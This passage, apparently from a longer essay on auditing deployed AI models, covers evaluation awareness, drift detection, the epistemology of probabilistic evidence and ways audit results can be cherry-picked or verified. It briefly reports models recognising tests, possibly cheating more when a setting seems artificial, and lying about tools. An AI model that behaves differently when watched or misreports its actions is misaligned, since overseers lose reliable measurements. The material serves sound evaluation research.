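Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In the OpenAI study, a separate run of GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those in each of six groups of traditional evaluations. The model's reasoning mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model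 or wanting help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about how others would check its work. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating. Another AI model rated how much such reasoning influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 51 and 73 for the two groups of tests and below 0.1 for real and simulated conversations. This makes it doubtful that failure rates in such tests match those in ordinary use. They could be higher or lower in tests, since a model might cheat more in a setting it considers artificial.

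The similar figures for real and simulated conversations are good evidence that the simulation avoids the usual signs of a test, but a model might still tell the two apart by some difference that doesn't make the simulated conversations look like tests. The researchers checked more directly whether a model could tell real sessions from simulated ones for coding agents. An unreleased agent can't safely work on live systems, so another model imitated the tools and wrote their responses. GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic imitation, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

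The customer-service auditor largely avoids this problem by sampling past conversations with real customers, but any failures in them have already happened.

### Changes after the audit

Within a month of an audit, the company may update the model, its instructions or its tools, and customers may start asking for different things. NIST's AI 800-4 report on monitoring deployed systems (2026) lists detecting such drift among the field's unsolved problems.

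A bound for one week may be out of date the next, because failure rates can change a good deal even when the model's name stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour in the OpenAI study, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during those weeks, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users and how much from the updates.

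Repeating a full audit every week would be expensive. A cheaper option is to test whether behaviour has changed since the last one. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, imagine a regulator that has certified a model and can afterwards only send it prompts. Their test, called behavioural shift auditing, uses bets like those in the adaptive audit described earlier:

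1. The regulator sends the same prompt to the certified model and the current one, and a program scores both answers from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity.
2. A small neural network turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It has learned from earlier prompts to give higher numbers to scores that are typical of the certified model.
3. The regulator starts with $1 and multiplies it each time by 1 plus the certified model's number minus the current model's number.
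4. If the money ever reaches $20, the regulator concludes that the behaviour has changed.

If the numbers are 0.1 and −0.1, the money grows by a factor of 1.2, and 17 such results in a row would take it past $20. If nothing has changed, the difference between the two numbers averages zero, so the bet is fair. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, as in the adaptive audit.

A regulator may not care about tiny changes, so the test has a tolerance setting. This setting reduces the winnings slightly at every step, so that the money tends to grow only if the change is large enough. In one experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference produced by changing only how randomly a model picks its words.

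The researchers tried the test on three small open models after removing the models' safety training. For Llama 3 8B, up to 2,000 prompts were enough to detect even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and more heavily altered versions needed fewer. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They also trained Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to safety, and it became more toxic every time. Training on one set, which included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, made it more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A company that updates a model for one purpose can therefore unintentionally change its failure rate on something else.

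With enough prompts, the test will detect any change in the measured scores that exceeds the tolerance, provided that the neural network learns well enough. If a limited run raises no alarm, that is weaker evidence that no such change has occurred. The test can miss behaviour tied to inputs that a sample will almost never contain. It also depends on the scoring program, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a reliable way to score some important behaviours, such as deception.

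A test with a low rate of false alarms can still miss real changes. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar collect several answers before and after a change and measure how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups. They then shuffle the answers between the groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In an experiment with eight models, they altered prompts in ways that should affect the answers and in ways that should not. When they set the threshold so that 5% of the irrelevant alterations raised an alarm, only 2% to 23% of the relevant ones did, depending on the model.

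An alarm means the scores have shifted by more than chance or the tolerance would explain. It doesn't measure the new failure rate, and if the regulator has not kept the scoring program fixed, an update to that program may be the cause. To replace the old bound, the auditor has to draw a new random sample and check the grader again.

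## Does very strong statistical evidence amount to knowledge?

Suppose the log is complete, the graders made no mistakes and nothing has changed since the audit. The 0.3% bound can then be wrong only if an unlucky draw missed the breaches. A larger sample makes such a draw less likely but doesn't rule it out. Philosophers disagree about whether someone with this evidence can know that the bound is correct. Much of the debate concerns the Miller–Rabin primality test, because a number that passes enough rounds is almost certainly prime but could still be composite.

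### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians are willing to use numbers that have passed the test for encryption, but they don't count a pass as establishing that a number is prime. A number goes on the list of largest known primes only after someone has proved that it is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes David Harel's remark that probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematical truth.

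Fallis, a philosopher, had argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for this policy, meaning none related to gaining truth or knowledge. His main example was a way to show that a network has no route visiting every point exactly once. As Easwaran describes it, an experimenter assigns a DNA sequence to each point, for each link makes a strand that sticks to the sequences of the two points it joins, and mixes many copies in a test tube. If such a route exists, a strand encoding it will almost certainly form. In a mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis noted that the DNA method avoids the worry that the primality test usually relies on computer-generated numbers that only look random. He was inclined to think that a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, ought to publish results confirmed by such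 methods.

Fallis looked for something that every accepted proof provides and a probabilistic proof doesn't. Certainty doesn't qualify, because not every accepted proof provides it. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to about 10,000 pages, and no one person has followed all of it. Easwaran agrees that proofs of this size almost certainly contain some invalid steps. Alfred Kempe's "proof" that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before anyone found the error.

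A demand for greater certainty doesn't fully explain why mathematicians accept proofs but reject random tests. They accept trial division, which proves that a number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root. For a 20-digit number, that can take about 10 billion divisions, whereas 20 rounds of the random Miller–Rabin test take a few thousand multiplications. Fallis argues that trial division can be less reliable because there are so many more chances for a slip. Counting steps exaggerates the difference, since a slip in trial division makes a composite number look prime only if it hides a divisor. But Fallis's argument requires only that some accepted proofs be less reliable than some rejected tests, and the 10,000-page classification of finite simple groups seems a clear case.

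Perhaps a proof gives certainty if every step is correct, while the test can mislead even if the computer makes no mistakes. Fallis replies that mathematicians accept proofs with missing steps. Kurt Gödel's first published argument for his second incompleteness theorem, about whether formal systems can prove their own consistency, only sketched an essential part, and nobody published a full proof for decades. Checking the written steps can't guarantee a conclusion that also depends on steps nobody has written down.

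The last candidate is independence from experience. Anyone who works through a long proof relies on paper or a computer to record the earlier lines. If that reliance is acceptable, relying on a computer to run the Miller–Rabin test should be too.

Machine-checked proofs, which were rare when Fallis wrote, have no missing steps, so the point about gaps does not apply to them. But they depend on working hardware and software, and mathematicians still accept many proofs that no program has checked.

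Fallis did find goals that would explain the policy. For example, mathematicians might want to avoid being wrong through bad luck alone. But he couldn't see why an unlucky error should be worse than a careless one, especially if the test leads to fewer errors overall.

### Knowledge without proof

Fallis could be right that mathematicians have no good reason to reject the test even if passing it doesn't give knowledge. The philosopher Alexander Paseau defends the further claim that it does. In *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, he gives three good candidates for mathematical knowledge without proof: Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, and the claim, based on tests and other evidence, that a particular number is prime.

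The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture includes more than a long run of successes. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, reports that mathematicians had checked every even number up to about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. They had also proved weaker versions, such as that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes. Larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways (at least 500 for those above 100,000), so an exception would require a sudden drop to zero. Pólya's conjecture failed after more than 900 million successes, which shows the risk of relying on successes alone.

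Paseau mainly argues that no leading account of knowledge rules out such cases. Some accounts require that a belief come from a reliable process, or that it could not easily have been false. A belief based on the best evidence short of proof can meet these conditions. Others, such as Alvin Goldman's early view that knowledge requires a causal connection with the fact known, don't apply to mathematics, so they give proof no special status there.

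Paseau grants that proof may be the best route to mathematical knowledge but denies that it must be the only one. Seeing for yourself is the best way to find out whether Ali was at a wedding, but you can also learn from several independent guests that he wasn't there. Mathematicians have relied on evidence other than proof even for axioms, the starting points of proofs. In the 1920s they adopted the axiom of replacement, now standard in set theory, because of what they could prove with it.

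Paseau wrote before Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The proof confirmed what the earlier evidence had suggested, but it doesn't settle whether mathematicians already knew that the hypothesis was true. Paseau accepts that someone holding a losing lottery ticket doesn't know in advance that it will lose, however small its chance of winning. Strong evidence for a true belief is therefore not always enough for knowledge, and anyone who defends knowledge without proof has to explain why cases like the Riemann hypothesis differ from lotteries.

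### Hamami's lottery argument

The philosopher Yacin Hamami argues that the primality test is too much like a lottery. His argument starts by supposing that a pass does give knowledge:

1. Someone runs the test on *n*, gets a pass, and on that basis alone knows that *n* is prime.
2. This person also knows the theorem that a prime has no witnesses.
3. They can therefore deduce, and so come to know, that any untried base they care to name is not a witness.
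4. Now imagine a lottery in which someone draws a base at random and wins if it is a witness. "This base is not a witness" is then a lottery proposition, like "this ticket will lose", and the only evidence for it is statistical.
5. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) hold that nobody can know a lottery proposition on statistical evidence alone.

If they are right, the person didn't know that *n* was prime in the first place.

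The usual reasons for the last step come from how people talk and act. Someone who knew that their ticket would lose could say so outright and throw it away, but ticket holders do neither. One might object that Hamami's lottery has no winning ticket if *n* is prime. Hamami answers with a case from Keith DeRose, in which a billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one number from 100 million, so there is a 99% chance that nobody wins. The ticket holders still don't seem to know that they have lost.

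Another way out is to deny that deduction always preserves knowledge. Many philosophers already deny something similar because of the lottery paradox. If I may believe of each of 10,000 tickets that it lost, I can combine those beliefs and conclude that every ticket lost, although I know that one won. But the lottery conclusion is improbable because the small risks of error add up across the tickets. Hamami's deduction adds no risk, because if *n* is prime, it passes the test for every base, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the belief it came from. Anyone taking this way out would therefore have to reject deduction even where it adds no risk.

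### Would the result have been different?

Robert Nozick proposed the tracking view of knowledge, and Sherrilyn Roush restated it in terms of probabilities. On this view, people know something only if they would probably not have believed it had it been false. Someone who believes their ticket will lose a fair lottery with a million tickets fails this condition, because they would have the same information if the ticket were going to win. Someone who uses the primality test meets it, because if *n* were composite, ten random bases would have shown this with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Easwaran thinks this puts the test in a better position than a lottery, but does not claim that it is enough for knowledge.

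Hamami replies that the claims about individual bases fail the condition, because if an untried base were a witness, the user would still believe that it wasn't. But this holds only if we take the ten passes as given. If any base is a witness, *n* is composite and at least 3/4 of all bases are witnesses, so the test would very probably have found one. So if we start from before the test, the user's beliefs about untried bases track the truth just as well as the belief that *n* is prime does.

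Hamami's objection to a different consequence of Roush's theory is stronger. Someone who knows that *n* is prime can deduce that this run of the test was not misleading, meaning that it didn't pass a composite number by luck. That belief doesn't track the truth, because anyone with a misleading run would hold it too. Roush's theory still counts it as knowledge, because the theory counts whatever people deduce from what they know. Hamami finds it absurd that someone could learn from running the test that the same run wasn't a fluke.

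Roush resists a similar conclusion in another case. Someone left ice cubes outside hours ago on a very hot day and has stayed indoors since. Roush holds that this person knows the ice has very probably melted, but not that it has. The person knows that ice left in the heat generally melts, and "generally" allows for exceptions. The theorem about primes allows for none, so the same reply doesn't work for the user of the test. Nozick's version avoids the problem by denying that deduction always extends knowledge, but many philosophers are unwilling to give up that principle.

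### Why bad luck might matter

Sharon Ryan and John Pollock give a different explanation of why strong evidence falls short in lotteries. On their account, a ticket holder has strong evidence that the ticket will lose, but also has evidence against this, because some ticket will or may win. Hamami applies this to the primality test, where the user knows beforehand that some composites will pass by luck. Someone who has seen many ravens, all of them black, doesn't know beforehand that exceptions exist, which may be why observation can establish that ravens are black.

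This argument seems to prove too much. Mathematicians also know in advance that some published proofs contain errors, and few people conclude that proofs never give knowledge. To separate the two cases, we have to distinguish errors that occur even when everyone does everything right from errors that occur because someone makes a mistake.

Martin Smith makes roughly this distinction in his account of justification. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, he compares a ticket holder who believes their ticket will lose with someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red. If the wall is white, something unusual must have happened, such as a trick of the lighting or a fault in the person's vision. A winning ticket needs no such explanation, because some ticket had to win. Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if an error would need more explanation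 than the truth would. He calls this kind of support normic.

A composite number can pass ten rounds of a probabilistic primality test through bad luck alone. If a theorem with a published proof turns out to be false, the proof or its assumptions must contain a mistake. This is one answer to Fallis's question about why unlucky errors should be worse than careless ones. Hamami adds that mathematicians can look for mistakes and repair them, so a flawed but repairable proof can eventually become a correct one that guarantees its conclusion. More rounds of the test reduce the risk of error but never guarantee the result.

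Someone who cares only about avoiding errors may not be persuaded, since an error is just as false whether or not it has an interesting explanation. In *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, McGlynn argues against Smith, defending the traditional view that a belief is justified if the evidence makes it likely enough.

Smith also argues that a justified belief should be somewhat resistant to contrary evidence. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, the odds against ticket 5472 are 9,999 to 1. Yet if a stranger mentions that 5472 won, we believe it at once. Smith concludes that we had no justification for thinking it had lost. But probabilities can explain just as well why we believe the stranger. A mistaken stranger could have named any of the 9,999 losing tickets, and so was unlikely to name 5472. If strangers report the winner correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over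 the losing tickets, the probability that 5472 won is also 90%.

Smith accepts that the ticket holder can know that the ticket has very likely lost, and Hamami accepts that the user of the test can know that *n* is very probably prime. Hamami also says that his argument concerns only knowledge, so it may still be reasonable to accept that *n* is prime. Easwaran warns against calling *n* "a probable prime", as though that were a kind of number. Having passed a test is a fact about a number's history, like having been written in red ink, and not a mathematical property.

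### What the auditor can know

After reading 1,000 randomly drawn conversations and finding no breach, the customer-service auditor might be tempted to claim that no conversation will fail, that the next conversation will be safe, or that the month's failure rate is below 0.3%.

"No conversation will fail" is not a lottery proposition, because lottery propositions are very probable and the audit doesn't make this one probable. If the auditor starts by treating every possible number of breaches in the month's 100,000 conversations as equally likely, the clean sample raises the probability that the month had no breaches to only about 1%. A more favourable prior could give a much higher figure, but most of the confidence would come from the prior. The claim also covers future months, which the auditor hasn't sampled.

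"The next conversation will be safe" is a lottery proposition. Even if the auditor knew that exactly one conversation in 1,000 was a breach, each new conversation would be like a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The auditor can say that the next conversation will very probably be safe, provided that it resembles the ones sampled. The auditor would have better evidence if engineers had established that the database never releases another customer's record. A breach would then call for an explanation, and the claim would no longer depend on statistics alone.

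Unlike "*n* is prime", the claim "the failure rate is below 0.3%" allows for exceptions, as does "ice left in the heat generally melts". If *n* is prime, every base passes, but if a month has fewer than 300 breaches, they could be in any of its conversations. The auditor therefore can't deduce that any particular unread conversation is safe, and Hamami's argument in its original form doesn't apply to the rate claim.

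However, the claim that the rate is below 0.3% also lets the auditor deduce that the sample was not one of the misleading ones. About 5% of the possible samples from a month with 300 breaches contain none of them, and the auditor would have drawn the same conclusion from any of those. The rate claim therefore still faces the lottery problem, with possible samples as the tickets instead of conversations. Increasing the sample from 1,000 clean conversations to about 4,600 reduces the chance of missing all the breaches from 5% to one in a million. This makes the claim far safer, but on Hamami's or Smith's view it still isn't knowledge.

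An auditor might at least be able to rule out having drawn a sample that is far out of line with the month's failure rate. Smith discusses a similar case in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, in which someone is about to flip 100 fair coins. It seems reasonable to believe that they won't all land heads, even though that sequence is exactly as likely as any other. Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow's theory allows people to dismiss extreme totals. On one version, we may believe that there will be between 42 and 58 heads, which has a probability of just over 90%.

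Smith objects by turning the coins into a lottery, with one ticket for each sequence. Suppose my ticket's sequence has 59 heads and Bruce's has 58. If I may believe that there will be at most 58 heads, I should want to swap tickets with Bruce, and perhaps pay to do so, although both tickets are equally likely to win. Smith tentatively concludes that we may believe only that extreme totals are very unlikely.

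Smith acknowledges that this view may lead to a wider scepticism. Thermometers and scales are also subject to random error, which a series of coin flips models well. If the possibility of an unlucky sample prevents the auditor from knowing the failure rate, similar reasoning may prevent people from knowing the temperature. That is a reason either to doubt the strict view or to conclude that people can manage well without knowledge in this demanding sense.

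The auditor can avoid the dispute by claiming less. The statement suggested earlier, that a clean sample would have been unlikely if the failure rate were higher, follows mathematically from the random draw. The claim that "the rate is very probably below 0.3%" is like what Hamami concedes about primes, but it also requires a prior for the failure rate.

### Deciding without knowing

For many purposes, it may not matter whether the auditor knows the rate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. People who have to act can then combine those probabilities with how good or bad each outcome would be.

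The company can decide whether to buy a filter against breaches without knowing whether the failure rate is below 0.3%. Suppose each breach costs $1,000, and a filter that would stop every breach costs $20,000 a month. The filter is worth buying if the company expects more than 20 breaches a month. With a uniform prior, a clean sample of 1,000 leaves an expected failure rate of about 0.1%, or 100 breaches in 100,000 monthly conversations, so the company should buy the filter. If good records of earlier versions lower the expected rate to 0.01%, or 10 breaches a month, it should not.

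A regulator that has to answer yes or no can use the same method. If wrongly approving a system would be 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the regulator should approve it when the probability that it meets the standard is above 95%. Approval then doesn't imply that anyone knows the system meets the standard.

This view handles decisions well, but it needs a prior and agreement on how bad each outcome would be, and a company and a regulator may disagree about both. It also leaves open what an auditor may assert. Smith points out that a person who believed something that turns out to be false has to admit an error, whereas a person who only gave it a high probability does not. If the rate is 0.4%, a certificate stating that it is below 0.3% is wrong, but a report that gave the same claim a probability of 95% could still have been a reasonable response to the evidence.

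### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo assesses claims without using a prior. She holds that data warrant a claim to the extent that it has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Like tracking, severity depends on how the result would have differed if the claim had been false. But severity comes in degrees, and Mayo uses it to judge how well tested a claim is, not how probable it is.

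The idea distinguishes between claims that a sample of 1,000 conversations with no breaches, drawn from a month of 100,000, might seem to support equally. For each claim, the table shows how likely the sample was to contain a breach if the claim was only just false.

| Claim about the month | Chance that the sample would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 0.5% | 99% |
| The failure rate is below 0.3% | 95% |
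| The failure rate is below 0.1% | 63% |
| The failure rate is below 0.01% | 10% |
| There were no breaches | 1% |

The auditor has tested the claim about 0.3% fairly severely but has hardly tested the claim that there were no breaches. Unlike the lottery argument, this gives the auditor a reason to collect more data, because a larger clean sample tests every claim in the table more severely.

Bayesians object that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies whose systems all failed in 0.4% of conversations, a few systems passed by luck and were wrongly certified, although the test had a 98% chance of exposing each one. Mayo replies to objections of this kind that the proportion of bad systems in a pool is a fact about the pool, not about how well anyone has tested a particular system. This is a fair defence of severity as a measure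 of testing, but a regulator who knows that most systems in the pool are bad should still take that into account when judging whether a system that passed is safe.

How severe a test is also depends on the grading. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of breach, a clean sample of any size does not test for that kind.

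## Can an audit's result be passed on to someone who does not trust the auditor?

An auditor who draws a sample properly knows that it was random, but a regulator who receives the report has only the auditor's word for it. A mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author, and this may be the real reason why mathematicians accept proofs and reject randomised tests.

### Proofs that a reader can check alone

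Fallis challenged philosophers to find something that accepted proofs provide and randomised tests don't. Easwaran's answer is transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, however the author found them. The word comes from Michael Rabin, who suggested at a meeting of logicians in 2005 that randomised tests lack this property but gave no clear account of it.

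A transferable proof may skip steps that experts can supply, and it may be too long for any one person to read. In a comment on the blog post *Deductive proofs*, Easwaran accepts that mathematicians learn a great deal by taking each other's word. But no accepted result has to depend on anyone's word, because an expert who doubts a step can check it.

Strangers can find mistakes in each other's proofs. *Deductive proofs* describes how Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Other mathematicians checked the argument, Terence Tao soon found a flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim. The post traces this kind of checking to ancient Greek debates in which one speaker tried to establish a conclusion and the other tried to block it. The opponent took nothing on trust, so the speaker had to justify every step.

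Easwaran calls transferability a social virtue. A mathematician working alone on an island would have no use for it, so they could rely on the Miller–Rabin test without any loss.

### Why a list of passed bases proves little

Suppose an author wants readers to believe that 65, which is 5 × 13, is prime. The author publishes correct calculations showing that 65 passes the Miller–Rabin test with the bases 8, 18, 47 and 57. Only six of the 64 possible bases let 65 pass, so four random bases would all do so only about once in 13,000 tries. But the author chose these four because 65 passes with them.

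A large composite number can pass a primality test for an enormous number of bases, so an author could often list 100 of them. Easwaran concludes that the reader has to trust the author not to have chosen the bases to fit the number. An honest author therefore has good reason to believe the number is prime, but a distrustful reader of the same calculations does not.

Mathematicians could try to solve this by agreeing on a fixed public list of bases, taken perhaps from the digits of π or a table of distances between stars. The author could no longer choose the bases, but Easwaran points out that the author might still choose the number. If a proof required only that some member of a large set be prime, the author could search the set for a composite that passes with every base on the list. For the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, one such composite is 3,215,031,751, which is 151 × 751 × 28,351.

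The author therefore needs fresh bases for each number, from a source such as the nanoseconds between keystrokes. A reader can't confirm that the bases came from keystroke timings.

Easwaran contrasts transferable results with reproducible ones, which others can test by repeating the procedure. Nobody can tell from a physics paper alone that the experiment took place, but physicists can repeat it, and a primality test is just as easy to repeat. Some experiments are harder to repeat. The analysis may have destroyed the only sample of a meteorite, or a second medical trial might mean giving patients a treatment that doctors now believe is worse. An audit can't be repeated either if the company has since deleted the model.

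### Can readers run the test themselves?

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that readers needn't care which bases the author used. Suppose a paper states that 2<sup>6,972,593</sup> − 1 is prime and invites readers to run as many rounds of Miller–Rabin as they need to be convinced. The author's choice of bases is a historical fact, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma in a different way, and nobody expects readers to verify such a remark by thinking about it. The mathematics in the paper consists of the claim and a method for checking it, so readers can check the claim without trusting the author.

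Easwaran anticipates this objection. A reader who repeats the test draws different bases and so follows different steps from the author, which wouldn't happen with a calculation that makes no random choices. The author has therefore given the reader a way to get new evidence, but not the argument that convinced the author.

But Jackson denies that readers of an ordinary proof always follow the same steps. To check the phrase "since 3/10 < 4/13" in a proof, one reader may compare 3 × 13 with 4 × 10, and another may compare decimals. A definition that required identical steps would exclude proofs that every mathematician accepts. One could drop that requirement and still forbid readers to run random trials, but Jackson thinks this would simply assume that deduction is better.

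Jackson seems right that nobody has to take a primality claim on trust. But while a reader who fills a gap in a proof can write down the missing steps for the next reader, one who runs random trials ends up like the author, convinced but with no record that should convince anyone else. Every new doubter has to run the trials again. This hardly matters for a test that takes a few minutes on a computer, but it matters a good deal for an audit that takes a company months of work.

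Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, agrees that understanding how mathematicians work requires considering the whole community's goals. But he argues that the goals transferability serves don't explain why mathematicians completely reject randomised tests. In the earlier mailing-list post, he had granted that the record of a test doesn't show that its bases were random. But he noted that scientists can fake data too, and the sciences still reach agreement.

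D'Alessandro argues in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* that mathematicians accept some proofs that aren't transferable. Grigori Perelman received credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, although his papers contained gaps and incorrect statements that other mathematicians repaired using his own methods. Referees don't usually check everything. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that they typically went line by line only through the parts of a proof that looked surprising or suspicious.

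D'Alessandro concludes that an accepted proof need only be "corrigible", meaning correct in outline and repairable by experts with existing methods. Randomised tests don't meet even this standard, because experts can't inspect a random draw made elsewhere the way they can find a wrong step in a written proof.

A competent reader can find and correct some mistakes in an audit report, such as a miscalculated error bound or a misjudged conversation that is printed in the appendix. But if the auditor threw away an earlier sample, the report may contain no trace of it.

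### Twenty samples and one report

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of conversations. A random sample of 300 contains no failures with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. An auditor who happens to draw a sample with no failures can claim, at the 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 1%.

Now suppose the auditor draws 20 separate samples of 300 and publishes only the best. The chance that at least one has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.049)<sup>20</sup>, or about 63%. The published report can include the sample size, the sampling method and all 300 transcripts, and every statement in it can be true. Yet the 20 samples together would contain about 60 failures in 6,000 conversations, enough for a good estimate of the real rate.

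When an AI model does the grading, extra samples take little effort. If the failure rate is 2%, only about one in 430 samples of 300 outputs will contain no failures, but a program could draw and grade that many samples without anyone outside the company noticing.

Even an honest auditor can bias the result. Audits often hit problems, such as a bug in the grading program, that justify starting again. An auditor who looks for such problems only after a bad result will discard more bad samples than good ones. Flexible grading has a similar effect. If the auditor excuses one failure in each sample, the chance that a sample of 300 appears to have no failures rises from 4.9% to about 20%.

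A reader who knew how many samples the auditor had drawn could allow for that number by requiring larger samples. With 600 conversations in each, the chance that at least one of 20 samples was clean would be below 5%. With 1,700 in each, it would be below 5% even for a million samples. The necessary sample size grows slowly with the number of samples drawn, but the reader still needs an upper limit on that number, and an ordinary report doesn't provide one.

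### What different readers can check

A reader who has only the report can check the arithmetic and, if the report includes transcripts, the grading. The reader can't check how the auditor chose the conversations or how many samples the auditor drew before the reported one, and is in the same position as someone who receives a list of bases.

A reader who can query the model can do what Jackson suggests. The reader should draw 300 new prompts from the same population rather than repeat the auditor's 300, because the auditor may have picked prompts that the model handles well. If the failure rate is 1%, the new sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. This works only if the company doesn't treat the reader specially. It could recognise a known tester's account and send those requests to a more cautious model, so a careful reader would also use ordinary accounts.

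Failures are easier to pass on than clean results. If an auditor finds a prompt that makes the model fail, anyone else with access can try it. Even if the prompt causes the failure in only 10% of runs, 22 runs give a 90% chance of seeing it again.

The customer-service audit is harder to repeat because a reader would need the company's private conversations. The company can't publish them without revealing customers' data, which the rule forbids. Outsiders might use public conversations instead, and Williams and colleagues tested how well this works for ChatGPT.

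The OpenAI researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to two older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish anonymised transcripts. The researchers picked 100,000 of these conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and counted the failures. They then compared the results with the failure rates in real ChatGPT use.

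The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 6 or 18. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can therefore learn something useful about a model from old public conversations, but they would often rank two similar models in the wrong order.

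Outsiders also cannot see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when looking for misconduct such as lying about tools. Without the reasoning, the average error for such misconduct on WildChat was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, though the difference may be due to chance.

An outsider can rerun the WildChat test but can't check how accurate it is, because only OpenAI can compare the forecasts with its private traffic. Williams and colleagues also caution that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat would be little help to someone checking the customer-service model, which fails only when it has another customer's records to reveal.

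### Publishing the plan first

In preregistration, the auditor publishes a plan before drawing the sample. The plan includes the rule, the population, the sample size, the grading procedure and what the auditor will report. If the plan specifies one sample of 300, the auditor can't openly replace a bad sample with a better one.

Registration also makes disappointing results harder to leave out. Williams and colleagues had registered a comparison between their simulation and a forecast of no change, and they reported it even though the simulation did no better overall.

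But readers still have to trust that the auditor didn't draw 19 samples before writing the plan. An auditor could also register 20 plans and publish the result of only one. A public registry that lists every plan, including those with no published result, would expose this, but it wouldn't show whether the auditor followed the plan.

### Letting a lottery choose the sample

The company and the auditor can go further and give up control of the random numbers:

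1. The company fixes the model and the log of the month's conversations, then publishes a fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short string that a cryptographic hash function calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The company names a future public event, such as next Saturday's national lottery draw.
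3. After the draw, a published program turns the winning numbers into a list of 300 conversations.

Anyone can run the program and get the same list of conversations. The company can't alter those conversations in advance, and the auditor can't draw a different sample.

The same procedure answers Easwaran's objection to a fixed list of bases. If the author publishes a number on Friday and takes the bases from Saturday's lottery, the author cannot choose either one to suit the other. Readers would still need to see every number published on Friday, because an author who published a million composites could later point to one that happened to pass.

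If a public lottery picks the sample, the reader has to trust the lottery, which is probably easier than trusting the auditor. But the draw doesn't show that the log was complete. If the company deleted records of breaches before calculating the log's fingerprint, the fingerprint would still match the shortened log.

Somebody also has to read the 300 conversations. The company could publish a separate fingerprint for each conversation in the log and show a regulator only the conversations that the lottery selected. The regulator could then confirm, without seeing the rest, that the company had not altered them since publishing the fingerprints.

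### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can read private conversations under a duty of confidentiality, so the public no longer has to rely on the company's own account. But people then have to trust the auditor and know who decides what gets published. Suppose a company hires 20 outside auditors, each honestly draws a random sample of 300 conversations, and the company publishes only one clean report. If the model fails 1% of the time, the company again has about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean report, although no auditor has done anything wrong. A contract that requires every auditor to publish would prevent this.

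If two auditors each draw their own sample and both must publish, they will both miss a 1% failure rate only about 0.24% of the time. That calculation covers only bad luck in the draw. If both use the same incomplete log or the same AI grader, they can easily make the same mistake.

### A check that convinces only one person

Cryptographers have studied a precise example of a check that convinces only the person who took part. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier learns nothing else (Vadhan, 2007, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*).

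The best-known illustration of a zero-knowledge proof is the cave story in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson. In the usual version, a passage splits into two branches that meet at a locked door, and Peggy claims to know the word that opens it. She walks down one branch while Victor waits outside. Victor tosses a coin to decide which branch she must come out of, and shouts his choice to her. If Peggy knows the word, she can always obey. If she doesn't, she can obey only when she is already in that branch, which is half the time. Without the word, her chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

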